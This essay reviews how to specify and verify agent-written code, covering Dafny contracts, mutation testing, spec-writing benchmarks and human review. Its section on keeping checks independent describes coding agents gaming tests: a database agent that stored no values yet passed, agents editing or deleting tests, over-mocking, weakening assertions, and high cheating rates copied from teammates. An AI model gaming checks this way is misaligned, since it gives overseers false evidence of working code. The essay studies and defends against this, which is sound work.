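Lahiri points out that tests of this kind can run before anyone has written the code, because they need only inputs and outputs. His example is a Dafny contract for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the contract strong, but automated testing showed that returning an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixed it, as in `Reserve`.

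### Changing the code to test the contract

If a correct program already exists, mutation testing can be used to test its contract. A tool makes a small change to the code, leaves the contract unchanged and runs the verifier again. If the altered program, called a mutant, still verifies, the contract may be too weak. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail to verify.

Here are six mutants of the correct version of `Reserve`:

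| Change | Weak contract | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| `qty <= stock` becomes `qty < stock` | Verifies | Fails |
| `qty <= stock` becomes `false` | Verifies | Fails |
| `qty <= stock` becomes `qty <= stock + 1` | Fails | Fails |
| `qty <= stock` becomes `qty < stock + 1` | Verifies | Verifies |
| `stock - qty` becomes `stock + qty` | Fails | Fails |
| After a refusal, `left := stock` becomes `left := 0` | Fails | Fails |

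Three of the six mutants fail under the weak contract, so its score is 3/6, or 50%. The full contract scores 5/6, or 83%. The only mutant it doesn't catch uses `qty < stock + 1`, which isn't wrong because it means the same as `qty <= stock` for whole numbers. Without this equivalent mutant, the weak contract scores 60% and the full contract 100%.

The score also depends on which changes the tool tries. If it had skipped the first two in the table, both contracts would have scored 3/4. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) describes a tool that makes 40 kinds of change. Amaral ran it on 794 real Dafny programs, inspected some of the mutants that still verified, and found five weak specifications, or one per 241 lines of code.

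Mutation can also test assertions inside a function. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small model, on adding assertions to correct programs. On scales from 0 to 1, the assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for rejecting mutants. A typical useless assertion checks that a list's length is at least zero.

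#### Evidence that anyone can recheck

Silva and colleagues replace the score with evidence about the individual contract. To show that a contract is weak, their tool looks for a mutant that still verifies and an input for which the mutant and the original give different outputs. For the weak version of `Reserve`, the `false` mutant and an order for three from a stock of ten would be enough. The original fills the order and leaves seven in stock, the mutant rejects the order, and Dafny accepts both.

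To show that a contract is strong, the tool generates a method that calls the function twice with the same input. For `Reserve`, it would look roughly like this:

```dafny
method SameAnswer(stock: int, qty: int)
  requires stock >= 0 && qty > 0
{
  var left1, ok1 := Reserve(stock, qty);
  var left2, ok2 := Reserve(stock, qty);
  assert left1 == left2 && ok1 == ok2;
}
```

Dafny checks the assertion using only the contract of `Reserve`, not its code, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows just one answer for each input. The full contract does, but the weak one allows the function to either accept or refuse an order for three.

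Silva and colleagues settled the question this way for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and 3,323 of the specifications were weak. That 85% share doesn't generalize, because one of the benchmarks includes a deliberately weak specification for each problem. People had also labelled 218 of the specifications by hand, and 20 of those labels were wrong. In 19 of the 20 cases, they had called a weak specification strong.

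A strong specification can still be wrong. The clause `ok <==> qty < stock` allows exactly one answer for every input, but that answer is wrong for an order that takes the whole stock. Some requirements allow several answers, so a weak specification isn't always a mistake.

Even carefully built systems have had such gaps. Silva and colleagues describe one in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the program still verified. In a warehouse, that fault could reserve goods twice for the same order.

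### Asking the user, and writing the contract twice

Known answers and mutants don't help if the person supplying them has misunderstood the requirement. Someone eventually has to ask the people who want the software what they meant, preferably without requiring them to read formal logic.

TiCoder asks users to confirm or reject test cases that distinguish the possible interpretations of a request. Lahiri explains that the system generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and shows the user one possible result. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the system might ask whether `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` should give `[2,2]`. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. The user can also reply that the case is undefined. In a small study, this kind of question helped developers judge code.

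The same approach would work for the warehouse contract. If one candidate has `<=` and another has `<`, the system would ask, "There are ten cups in stock and a customer orders ten. Should we accept?" But it can ask only about cases where its candidates differ. If every candidate allows only filling an order completely or refusing it, the system won't ask the warehouse about sending part of an order. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

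Two people or agents can also find such questions by writing the specification separately from the same request. A verifier then tries to prove that each version implies the other. If one version uses `<=` and the other uses `<`, the proof fails, and the solver can produce a case where they differ, such as an order for one cup when only one is in stock.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes a related procedure for eligibility rules. One agent writes the rules as a Dafny predicate, and another writes a method that should reach the same decisions. If the method called the predicate, the two would always agree without any independent work, so a separate check looks for such calls. The procedure also mutates the eligibility conditions to test whether the agreed specification is sensitive to them.

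Disagreement is more informative than agreement here, because two agents running on the same model may share a misreading.

Having a model review the finished specification would be simpler, but it isn't very reliable. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications, after tests had already found a concrete error in each. It approved 49 of them, or 26%.

### How well models write specifications

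Several studies from 2026 measure this ability, and their best scores range from 16% to 78%. Most give the model a short programming problem in prose and ask for a formal contract. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for the contract in Rocq and also shows the model a working program. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a C program containing an assertion and asks it to add the contracts and loop invariants that a verifier needs to prove the assertion.

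| Study | Task | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues | Verus contracts for 581 problems | The contract classifies every test input and output correctly | 77.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Nair and colleagues | Lean contracts for 189 problems | The postcondition accepts all the right outputs and rejects all the wrong ones | 57.6% of the 165 problems measured (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
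| Xie and colleagues | Verus contracts for 1,006 problems | The precondition matches an expert's, and the postcondition passes every test | 57.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocq contracts for 164 problems | A model can prove that the contract accepts every right answer, and can't prove that it accepts a wrong one | 28.0% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| Xu and colleagues | Annotations for 360 recent C programs | The verifier proves the assertion, and the model has altered neither the assertion nor the program | 15.7% on the first attempt (DeepSeek-R1) |

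Much of the spread comes from the test conditions. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues gave each agent up to 75 minutes, a budget of $2.50, documentation and access to the verifier, whereas Xie and colleagues asked for a single answer. In the C study, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15.7% to 45.8% when an agent pipeline gave it the verifier's feedback. That study tested only open-weight models, and developers have released stronger models since all these experiments.

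Some of the scores depend on proof writing or testing software as well as on the specification. In the Rocq study, contracts written by human experts accepted all the right answers only 30.5% of the time, because the model writing the proofs often failed. Gemini's 28.0% is therefore close to the highest score possible with this method. In the study by Nair and colleagues, 11 of the 70 failures in the best configuration were definite errors in the testing software and the other 59 were unresolved, so the true success rate may well be higher than 57.6%.

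The reference answers can be wrong as well. Nair and colleagues found a misplaced condition in the CLEVER benchmark's contract for the area of a triangle. The contract accepts any result unless the base is zero, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3.

Models made both kinds of error. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues took many of their test cases from "hacks" on the contest site Codeforces, inputs that competitors submit to break one another's programs. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and correct outputs. Being able to solve a problem didn't ensure that the model wrote a correct contract for it. The researchers had comparable Python results for 187 of the problems with faulty contracts, and the model had solved 153 of them.

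Xu and colleagues found that some models made the proof easier by changing what they had to prove. One program set every element of an array to zero and asserted that every element was zero, but a model weakened the assertion to allow ones as well. Success rates fell by about 20% on average when they excluded such answers.

### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing what to prove. For a queue shared by several threads, for example, someone must first decide whether to rule out memory errors, guarantee that items leave in the order they arrived, or prove something else. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations happen in a single step. If they choose the wrong property, even a valid proof gives the wrong result. Lahiri similarly argues that verifiers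 have matured over decades but have nothing to check until someone provides a specification.

The benchmark results seem to contradict this. GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable contracts for 57.2% of the VeriContest problems but acceptable proofs for only 13.8%, even when given a correct contract and correct code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) also calls proof generation the bottleneck on this benchmark. VCG's results on VeriContest show the same pattern. Of its 6,870 attempts, 5,325 never produced a fully verified program, while 229 failed the hidden tests and 781 passed them but had a specification that failed the benchmark's checks.

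But a failed proof is much easier to deal with than a wrong specification, because the verifier reports the failure and the agent can try again. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate at proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. A wrong specification produces no error message, so an error is more likely to survive in the specification than in the proof, even though the proof may still take more of the agent's effort.

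A good reply to the bottleneck argument is that many useful specifications are easy to write. "This program never crashes" means much the same for every library, so Anthropic and Theorem could apply it to 239 entry points without describing what each library is for. The specification is weak by DafnyCert's definition, but trying to prove it still exposed real bugs.

Lahiri recommends lightweight partial specifications as guardrails for the most ambiguous parts of a request. He cites an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, in which postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight.

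This reply is weaker for business rules, because no general property of software determines whether a warehouse should accept an order for its last ten cups. Even so, a partial specification and a few tests can each catch errors that the other misses. A proof that the stock never goes negative would rule out the version of `Reserve` that accepts one item too many, and the three example tests would rule out the version that refuses every order.

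## Keeping the checks independent of the agent

A specification protects the warehouse only as long as the agent has to satisfy it. An agent that works until a check passes may write code that passes without doing the job. If the agent can also edit the check, it can make the check easier to pass instead of improving the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check in a way that defeats its purpose.

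An agent may write code that works only for the cases in the tests, change or delete a test, or interfere with the program that runs the tests. If it writes the tests, they may be too weak to catch its mistakes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of this requires an intention to deceive. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the best-scoring one will find gaps in the specification as well as real improvements. Other weak checks are honest mistakes, like the contract for `Reserve`. The remedy is much the same in each case: the agent shouldn't control the standard its work has to meet.

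### A database that didn't store its values

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system the team built at Berkeley. Jitskit uses several agents to design, write and test a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents had to make the database as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness tests.

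After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a roughly sixfold increase in speed, and the correctness tests still passed. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found that the database no longer stored the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one when a test read it. Real customers' data doesn't follow a formula, so this database could not have returned it.

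Krentsel and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, write that the missing requirement is that the database must preserve whatever values its clients supply. They say few people would think to write this down ("certainly we didn't!").

Writing the requirement down would not have been enough, because the same tests would still have passed. The sample specification printed by Liu and colleagues already includes the requirement that a read return the last value written. Trying to prove this for every possible value would have exposed the fault, but tests that used only predictable values could not. The requirement therefore needs to be checked with values that the agent can't predict. Liu and colleagues recommend generating new random values for each run, and also testing the database after a restart and when memory is short.

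Proving code correct doesn't stop an agent from overfitting to a speed benchmark. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a formally verified database engine written by agents, which reportedly ran 22 to 61 times as fast as two established engines. The post traces the largest gains to preparing for the benchmark's particular queries. In another mode, the code relied on assumptions about how the benchmark generates its data. The code checks those assumptions, so its answers may well be right, but its benchmark speeds are a poor guide to how fast it would run on other data.

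### How often agents exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing the tests of two benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, for example by altering one expected answer. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions. With one altered answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

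Those models date from 2025. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents in ten kinds of work. In the software category, agents had to fix an issue from its description, although the project's history contained the official fix. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked for it, while the worst agent did on 68% of tasks. These tasks don't involve contradictory tests, so the figures can't show whether models have improved since ImpossibleBench. Good behaviour in one category also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the others. GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate across all ten was 72%, compared with 11% for Opus 5.5.

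*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is a closer successor to ImpossibleBench. Its experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When working alone, 7% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna did so. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

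Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that correct code could not pass, which would explain why many copied rejected work. A team should therefore remove cheating code from anything later agents will read, instead of just marking it as rejected.

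Starting each task in a new session also seems wise. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

The 94% figure is not a forecast for ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a faulty test. But 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. A gate applies the same rule, so its tests need to be correct.

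### Tests that replace the real system

An agent can also make a test easier to pass, without breaking any rule, by replacing part of the system with a mock, a stand-in such as a fake database that always reports success. Programmers often use mocks to make tests fast and repeatable, but a pass shows only that the code works with the mock. If a mock confirms every reservation, the warehouse's tests can pass even though the real database would refuse some reservations.

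Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects that had set up a coding agent. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

These figures don't settle the question in the title, because Hora and Robbes did not assess whether each mock was necessary or hid a fault, and people may give agents work that calls for more mocks. Still, the difference is a good reason to run at least some acceptance tests against a real database, whoever wrote the other tests.

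### Separate authors for the specification and the code

The most basic protection is for someone other than the coding agent to decide what counts as correct. In their survey, Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately who proposes a test's input, who determines the expected output and what confirms that output. An agent can propose thousands of inputs without much risk if the expected outputs come from elsewhere, so people don't have to write every test.

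For example, DoltHub used agents to build a database called DoltLite, and had an agent write tests that compared DoltLite's results with those of Dolt, an existing product (DoltHub, 2026). This was the project's first agent-written test suite to find real bugs. Dolt, which the agent had not written, supplied the expected results.

Where no such product exists, a second agent can write the tests. This takes more tokens and time, and Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may miss the same things. Jitskit's auditor agent reads the code, looks for shortcuts and adds tests to block them. Liu and colleagues run it only every few rounds because reading the whole program is expensive.

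The databases that Jitskit produced outperformed the best existing system on all 18 specifications. Claude Code alone, running the same model, gamed the benchmark on several of them and was slower on others. But Claude Code also lacked Jitskit's planner and critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the auditor's contribution, and it was a person who noticed the database that stored nothing.

### Read-only tests

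If the agent can read and run the tests but not change them, it gets feedback without being able to make the tests easier to pass. The simplest way to arrange this is for the gate to use its own copy of the tests, so that the agent's edits to them don't affect the result.

Zhong and colleagues compared read-only tests with editable ones on SWE-bench. Making the tests read-only prevented edits without reducing the agents' success on ordinary tasks. It was especially effective for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Other models more often wrote code that treated the tested cases specially, which read-only files can't prevent.

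The drawback is that when an agent finds an outdated test, it has to wait for someone to correct it, even if the only problem is a renamed function. A team can reduce the waiting by locking only its acceptance tests and letting the agent manage its own tests in a separate folder.

### Held-out tests

An agent can't fit its code to a held-out test suite because it never sees the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses such suites to evaluate programs that agents write from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements.

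The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Giving agents more rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, because they often patched individual features without improving the design those features shared.

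Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. One agent did produce a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but features that fail to work together may also result from poor design. The hidden tests are useful in both cases, because a team relying on the visible results would have accepted a program that didn't work.

Giving the agent one test suite to work with and keeping another for the final decision is better than hiding every test. When Zhong and colleagues hid every test, cheating fell almost to zero, partly because an agent can't match a wrong answer that it never sees. But success on ordinary tasks also fell, because the agents had lost useful feedback. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, also advises keeping some evaluation cases out of the agent's development loop.

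Somebody has to write the second suite and keep it consistent with the requirements. Each time the team shows the agent a hidden test that failed, that test becomes visible, and the team needs a new hidden one. Using random inputs is a partial solution that takes little work. The property-based test of `reserve` draws new numbers on every run, so the agent can know the rule without knowing which cases it will face.

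Testing with new kinds of input can also help. DoltHub found one of its last speed problems by testing with text keys, after its agents had optimised the database for whole numbers.

### Human approval for changes to the specification

A person should approve any change to a requirement, a contract or an acceptance test before it takes effect. On GitHub, the warehouse team could arrange this with a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

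```
/requirements/        @warehouse/stock-team
/contracts/           @warehouse/stock-team
/tests/acceptance/    @warehouse/stock-team
/.github/             @warehouse/stock-team
```

If the project's settings require approval from code owners, GitHub won't merge a change to any of these folders until a member of the stock team approves it. The last line protects the `.github` folder, which contains the `CODEOWNERS` file itself and the instructions for running the tests. The agent also needs its own account, without the right to approve changes or bypass the rule.

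None of these studies isolates the effect of human approval. Reviewing requests takes attention, and people who receive dozens a day will probably start approving them unread. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people should keep authority over consequential decisions without reviewing every step. For the warehouse, that means locking a small set of documents that state the business rules and letting the agent change everything else, subject to the other checks.

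### A way to report a contradiction

An agent facing a test that contradicts the specification needs an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by asking for human intervention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The option slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks.

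The wording of the instructions also affected how often the models cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. When the prompt also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to write code just to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

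Giving agents a way to report a faulty test does not always stop them from cheating. Vaid's agents could also report the test, and most still cheated after seeing a teammate do so successfully. A note in the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when nobody had yet accepted the cheat. In one such experiment, a warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18.

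A useful report names the test and the requirement it contradicts, and gives an input for which the two require different outputs. Someone has to respond to these reports, and some will be false alarms. But ignoring reports is risky, because a faulty test will keep rejecting correct code and accepting code that cheats.

### Telling a correction from a weakening

Some edits to tests are legitimate. When the warehouse team introduced the `Quantity` type, every test that called `reserve(10, 3)` had to call `reserve(10, Quantity(3))` instead, although the expected answers stayed the same. Tests can also be wrong from the start. Krentsel and colleagues note that the people who screened SWE-bench removed tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes. Phan and colleagues caution that agents given inconsistent tests may repair them openly, so a study that counts every edited test as cheating can overstate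 how often agents cheat.

A reviewer can't always tell from the edit itself. Suppose that a change makes the test of `reserve(10, 10)` expect `(10, False)` instead of `(0, True)`, so that the function must now refuse an order for the entire stock. This is a correction if the warehouse has decided to keep one of each item on display. It is a weakening if the agent wrote `<` where it needed `<=`, saw the test fail and changed the expected answer. The edited line is identical in both cases, so the reviewer needs a record of what happened around it:

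| What to record | A correction | A weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the edit | The warehouse keeps one of each item on display | The test didn't match the code |
| Requirements | Someone changed R1 and R2 first | R1 and R2 are unchanged |
| Who decided | The warehouse manager | Only the agent |
| Order of changes | Requirement, then test, then code | Code, then test |
| Full Dafny contract | Changed to match the new requirement | Unchanged, and the new code fails it |

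The last row shows the benefit of stating an important rule in more than one form. An agent that changes only the test will still fail the contract.

Putting test edits in separate commits makes the order of changes easy to see. The gate can also run the old tests on the new code, list every failure, and require an explanation for each. The team can keep a few deliberately faulty versions of `reserve` and run the new tests on those too. If a faulty version used to fail and now passes, that is a warning sign unless a requirement has changed. The agent can draft the explanations, but the approvals and the history of the requirements should come from records it can't edit.

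The same reasoning applies to shortcuts in the code. In another of Liu and colleagues' runs, Jitskit produced a fast database that worked only because the keys in the test data were closely spaced whole numbers. Liu and colleagues recommend adding this property to the specification if a team's real keys will always have it, which makes the shortcut a legitimate optimisation, and otherwise scrambling the keys in the tests so that the shortcut fails.

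## What people review when machines check the code

If an agent can't change the requirements, contracts and acceptance tests, perhaps a person can review those instead of the code. Kleppmann (2025) argues for this division of work in *Prediction*. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he imagines programmers ignoring generated code as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

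The argument depends on four premises: the specification is shorter than the code, people can read it, the check is sound, and people know what the specification leaves out. Kleppmann relies mainly on soundness, which has the best support. The other three hold for some programs but fail for many.

### Length and readability

A specification saves a lot of reading when a program's purpose is much simpler than its workings. Crichton's *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (2026) gives the example of a bitset, which stores a set of numbers as individual bits. A set of numbers from 0 to 127 fits into two 64-bit integers, and the code has to find the right bit for each number. The specification only requires a bitset to behave like an ordinary mathematical set. Crichton largely wrote the specifications himself and used AI heavily for the proofs, much as Kleppmann envisages.

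Reviewing the specification instead of the code saves less reading when the code implements business rules. The Dafny contract for `Reserve` has five clauses and the body has seven lines, so the contract is hardly quicker to read. If the warehouse adds a limit for new customers and an exception for hospitals, both the contract and the body will grow. The contract is still useful to a reviewer, because an agent may rewrite the body many times while the contract stays the same.

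A short specification can also be hard to read. Deleting one character turns `<==>` into `==>`, and the function no longer has to fill any orders. Kleppmann accepts that reading formal specifications takes expertise and careful thought. Even that may not be enough, since Silva and colleagues found that people sometimes judge a weak contract to be strong.

Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing some subtleties is manageable. But a reviewer who reads only the translation is trusting a language model at a step the verifier can't check. Concrete cases are safer to review because people can judge them without reading Dafny.

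### What a proof leaves people to trust

Kleppmann's best point is that a proof checker will reject any invalid proof a model writes. The checker itself could have bugs, but one way to find them is to run the same proof through independent checkers. Lean (2026) lists versions of the Lean kernel written independently in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

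The kernel is only one part of the trusted base. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the rest for a project that translates Rust code into Lean and proves it correct there. People must trust the Rust compiler, two translation tools and some Lean proof commands that run compiled code. They must also trust that other programs meet the preconditions and that each specification matches the published standard. Checking that match takes careful human review and testing. People don't need to review the proofs, loop invariants or intermediate contracts, because Lean checks them.

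Careful projects also publish what their proofs omit, so anyone who relies on the proofs can take the limits into account. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) lists what the Signal proofs leave out: group chats, the phone apps, key generation, use across several devices, and attacks that exploit timing or power consumption.

But people can list only the omissions they have noticed. Someone had to read the code of the Berkeley researchers' database to discover that it stored nothing. A program can also meet its contract and do something extra, such as copying customers' addresses into a public log. A programmer can ignore machine code because the source code already determines what the program should do. The comparison with compilers fails because a specification usually covers only part of the behaviour, and the agent chooses the rest.

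### Reading 26,000 lines

In the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues ask people to trust 26,000 lines, 0.4% as many as the 6.5 million lines of proof. That percentage makes the review look easier than it is. If the agents had taken twice as many lines to prove the same theorems, the percentage would have fallen to 0.2%, but people would have had just as much to read.

The size of the code is a better measure. Antipov (2026) gives it as 560 KB in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*. An AArch64 instruction is four bytes, so the program has at most about 140,000 instructions, or roughly five for each trusted line. A human reviewer would read the Rust source, which is probably much shorter. The proofs may therefore save people little reading, though they give a far stronger guarantee than reading could.

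Later projects can reuse the part of the trusted text that describes the processor, but the first review would still take one person 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, at 200 lines an hour. That pace seems optimistic for definitions that combine cryptography with formal logic. The definitions also depend on one another, so a mistake in the model of a single instruction could undermine every theorem about code that uses that instruction, and the proof checker might still accept the proofs.

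According to VPNLab.io, people reviewed every specification in the project. The agents also flagged some material for closer human review, which EconoTimes puts at about 1% of the codebase and VPNLab.io at about 1% of the proofs. If VPNLab.io is right, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the length of the trusted text.

### From intent to receipt in PDD Kit

PDD Kit is a prototype for proof-driven development (PDD) that tries to move people's attention from code to intent. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a joint project of Microsoft Research and GitHub Next, GitHub's research group.

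A team first states what it wants in ordinary language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" (a token is a digital pass that proves who a user is). PDD Kit reads the existing code, asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document called the intent artifact. The plan also sets a trusted boundary, which separates what the tool will try to prove from what it can't prove. Two reviewers must approve the plan.

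The parts of the intent that can be formalised become `requires` and `ensures` clauses in Verus. For the warehouse, reviewers might approve the sentence "accept an order exactly when there is enough stock", and the matching clause would be `ensures ok == (qty <= stock)`.

Verus then checks whether the agent's code meets the clauses for every input. Tests cover the trusted parts, such as a third-party cryptography library, and a language model looks for gaps. Gaps go back to the coding agent, while contradictions in the specification go back to the team to decide. The finished pull request comes with a receipt. PDD Kit labels each result by how it was verified, so a reviewer can see which parts Verus proved, which only have tests, and which the team is taking on trust.

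The approvals are meant to prevent what Lavaee and colleagues call "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves something too weak to matter. They consider a green check mark on the wrong specification worse than none, because it looks like assurance. But they promise that users won't need a background in formal methods. Reviewers without one can judge the sentence about orders and stock, but they can't easily tell whether the Verus clause means the same thing. The translation is still a weak point, and the language model's search for gaps is only a partial safeguard.

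*Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (Le Fil IA, 2026) is an AI-written summary of a Microsoft Research post about a trial on Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust. The team verified the shop's login logic and found existing bugs. The developer reviewed the intent but did not read the generated code line by line. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one component of a demonstration, and the summary gives no review times.

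So far, the time savings appear only in a diagram by Lavaee and colleagues. It shows a long code review shrinking to a quick look at the receipt, but its caption describes the widths as "illustrative, not measured". The diagram also shows a longer planning stage, so a team might spend as much time reviewing as before, only earlier.

### Evidence files

Some requirements cannot be decided by a program. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. A program can check that the warning is there, but whether it is prominent is a matter of judgement. Matsakis lets an agent make that judgement and has it write an evidence file recording its conclusion, its reasons and the inputs it used.

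His tool Habeas Codicem adds a test that passes only if an agent has explained how the code satisfies each requirement. If a function or test carries a label linking it to the requirement, the agent must include it among the inputs. An evidence file for the warehouse might look like this:

```yaml
requirement: >
  The checkout page tells the customer clearly
  why the warehouse refused an order.
inputs:
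  orders/checkout.py#show_refusal: 4be1c07a
  tests/acceptance/test_refusal.py: 90c75d12
conclusion: satisfied
reasons: >
  The message appears above the order form, in the same
  size as the total, and names the product that is short.
```

The codes after the inputs are hashes, short values that a program calculates from each input's contents. If someone edits `show_refusal`, its hash no longer matches and the gate fails, which is meant to make an agent reconsider the requirement. But the gate can't check whether the reasons are good, so an agent could pass by updating the hash and leaving the old reasons in place.

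Matsakis argues that the files help anyway. He thinks an agent that has to address a requirement explicitly will generally meet it better. Other agents can also recheck the reasons later, even if nothing has changed, and may notice what the first one missed. He calls this a correctness ratchet. The name is a little optimistic, because a later agent could also replace a correct judgement with a wrong one, and he gives no measurements of how often either happens.

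The method also suits rules that someone could formalise but probably won't. Matsakis is working on a project at Amazon that analyses how much memory groups of servers use. One of its rules requires the program to follow every chain of outdated components to its replacements, and to count a group only once where chains meet. Stating this in logic would require precise definitions of the chains and of everything reachable through them. Matsakis would trust an agent to get the rule right, since it is more tedious than complex. He also expects developers to skip proofs wherever the harm from a mistake wouldn't justify the time and effort of a proof.

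### Experiments with human reviewers

There is little direct evidence that specifications help people judge generated code. The best-known experiment is the 2024 user study of TiCoder by Fakhoury and colleagues. The 15 programmers in the study were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly when TiCoder asked them about test cases, and they reported less mental effort. This supports showing people concrete examples, but it is much less informative about whether they could review a Verus clause or a receipt for thousands of lines of code.

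Studies from 2026 mostly test models and provide only incidental evidence about human readers. The experts who reviewed the VeriContest specifications missed some weak ones, and most of the spec users in Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues' study didn't read their documents in full. Neither finding comes from a controlled comparison, but both make it risky to assume that people who no longer read the code will read the specification thoroughly instead.

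There is far more evidence on reliability than on review, because researchers can run agents on hundreds of tasks overnight, whereas experienced reviewers are hard to recruit and expensive. An experiment on review would also have to plant faults in both the code and the specification, because if it measured only time, reviewers who skipped the code would look efficient even when they missed obvious faults in it.

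### Accepting a change to `reserve`

Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Verification* that the person who owns a change is now "reviewing evidence and not just diffs" (lists of changed lines). Suppose an agent submits a pull request that connects `reserve` to the warehouse database, and every check passes. The code uses the single command that checks the stock and subtracts from it. It also adds a retry, which sends the command again if the database doesn't answer within two seconds.

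| Check | What the pass covers | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Three example tests | Orders for 3, 10 and 12 from a stock of 10 | Whether the warehouse wants these answers |
| Property test | The stock formula, on every pair of numbers that the tool generated | Whether the formula is the right rule |
| Type check and schema | Quantities are positive whole numbers | Whether the warehouse sells anything by weight |
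| TLA+ model | Two simultaneous requests, in every possible order | Whether the code takes the same steps as the model |
| Import check and database permissions | Other modules can't import the stock-writing code or change the table themselves | Whether the inventory module's own commands are right |
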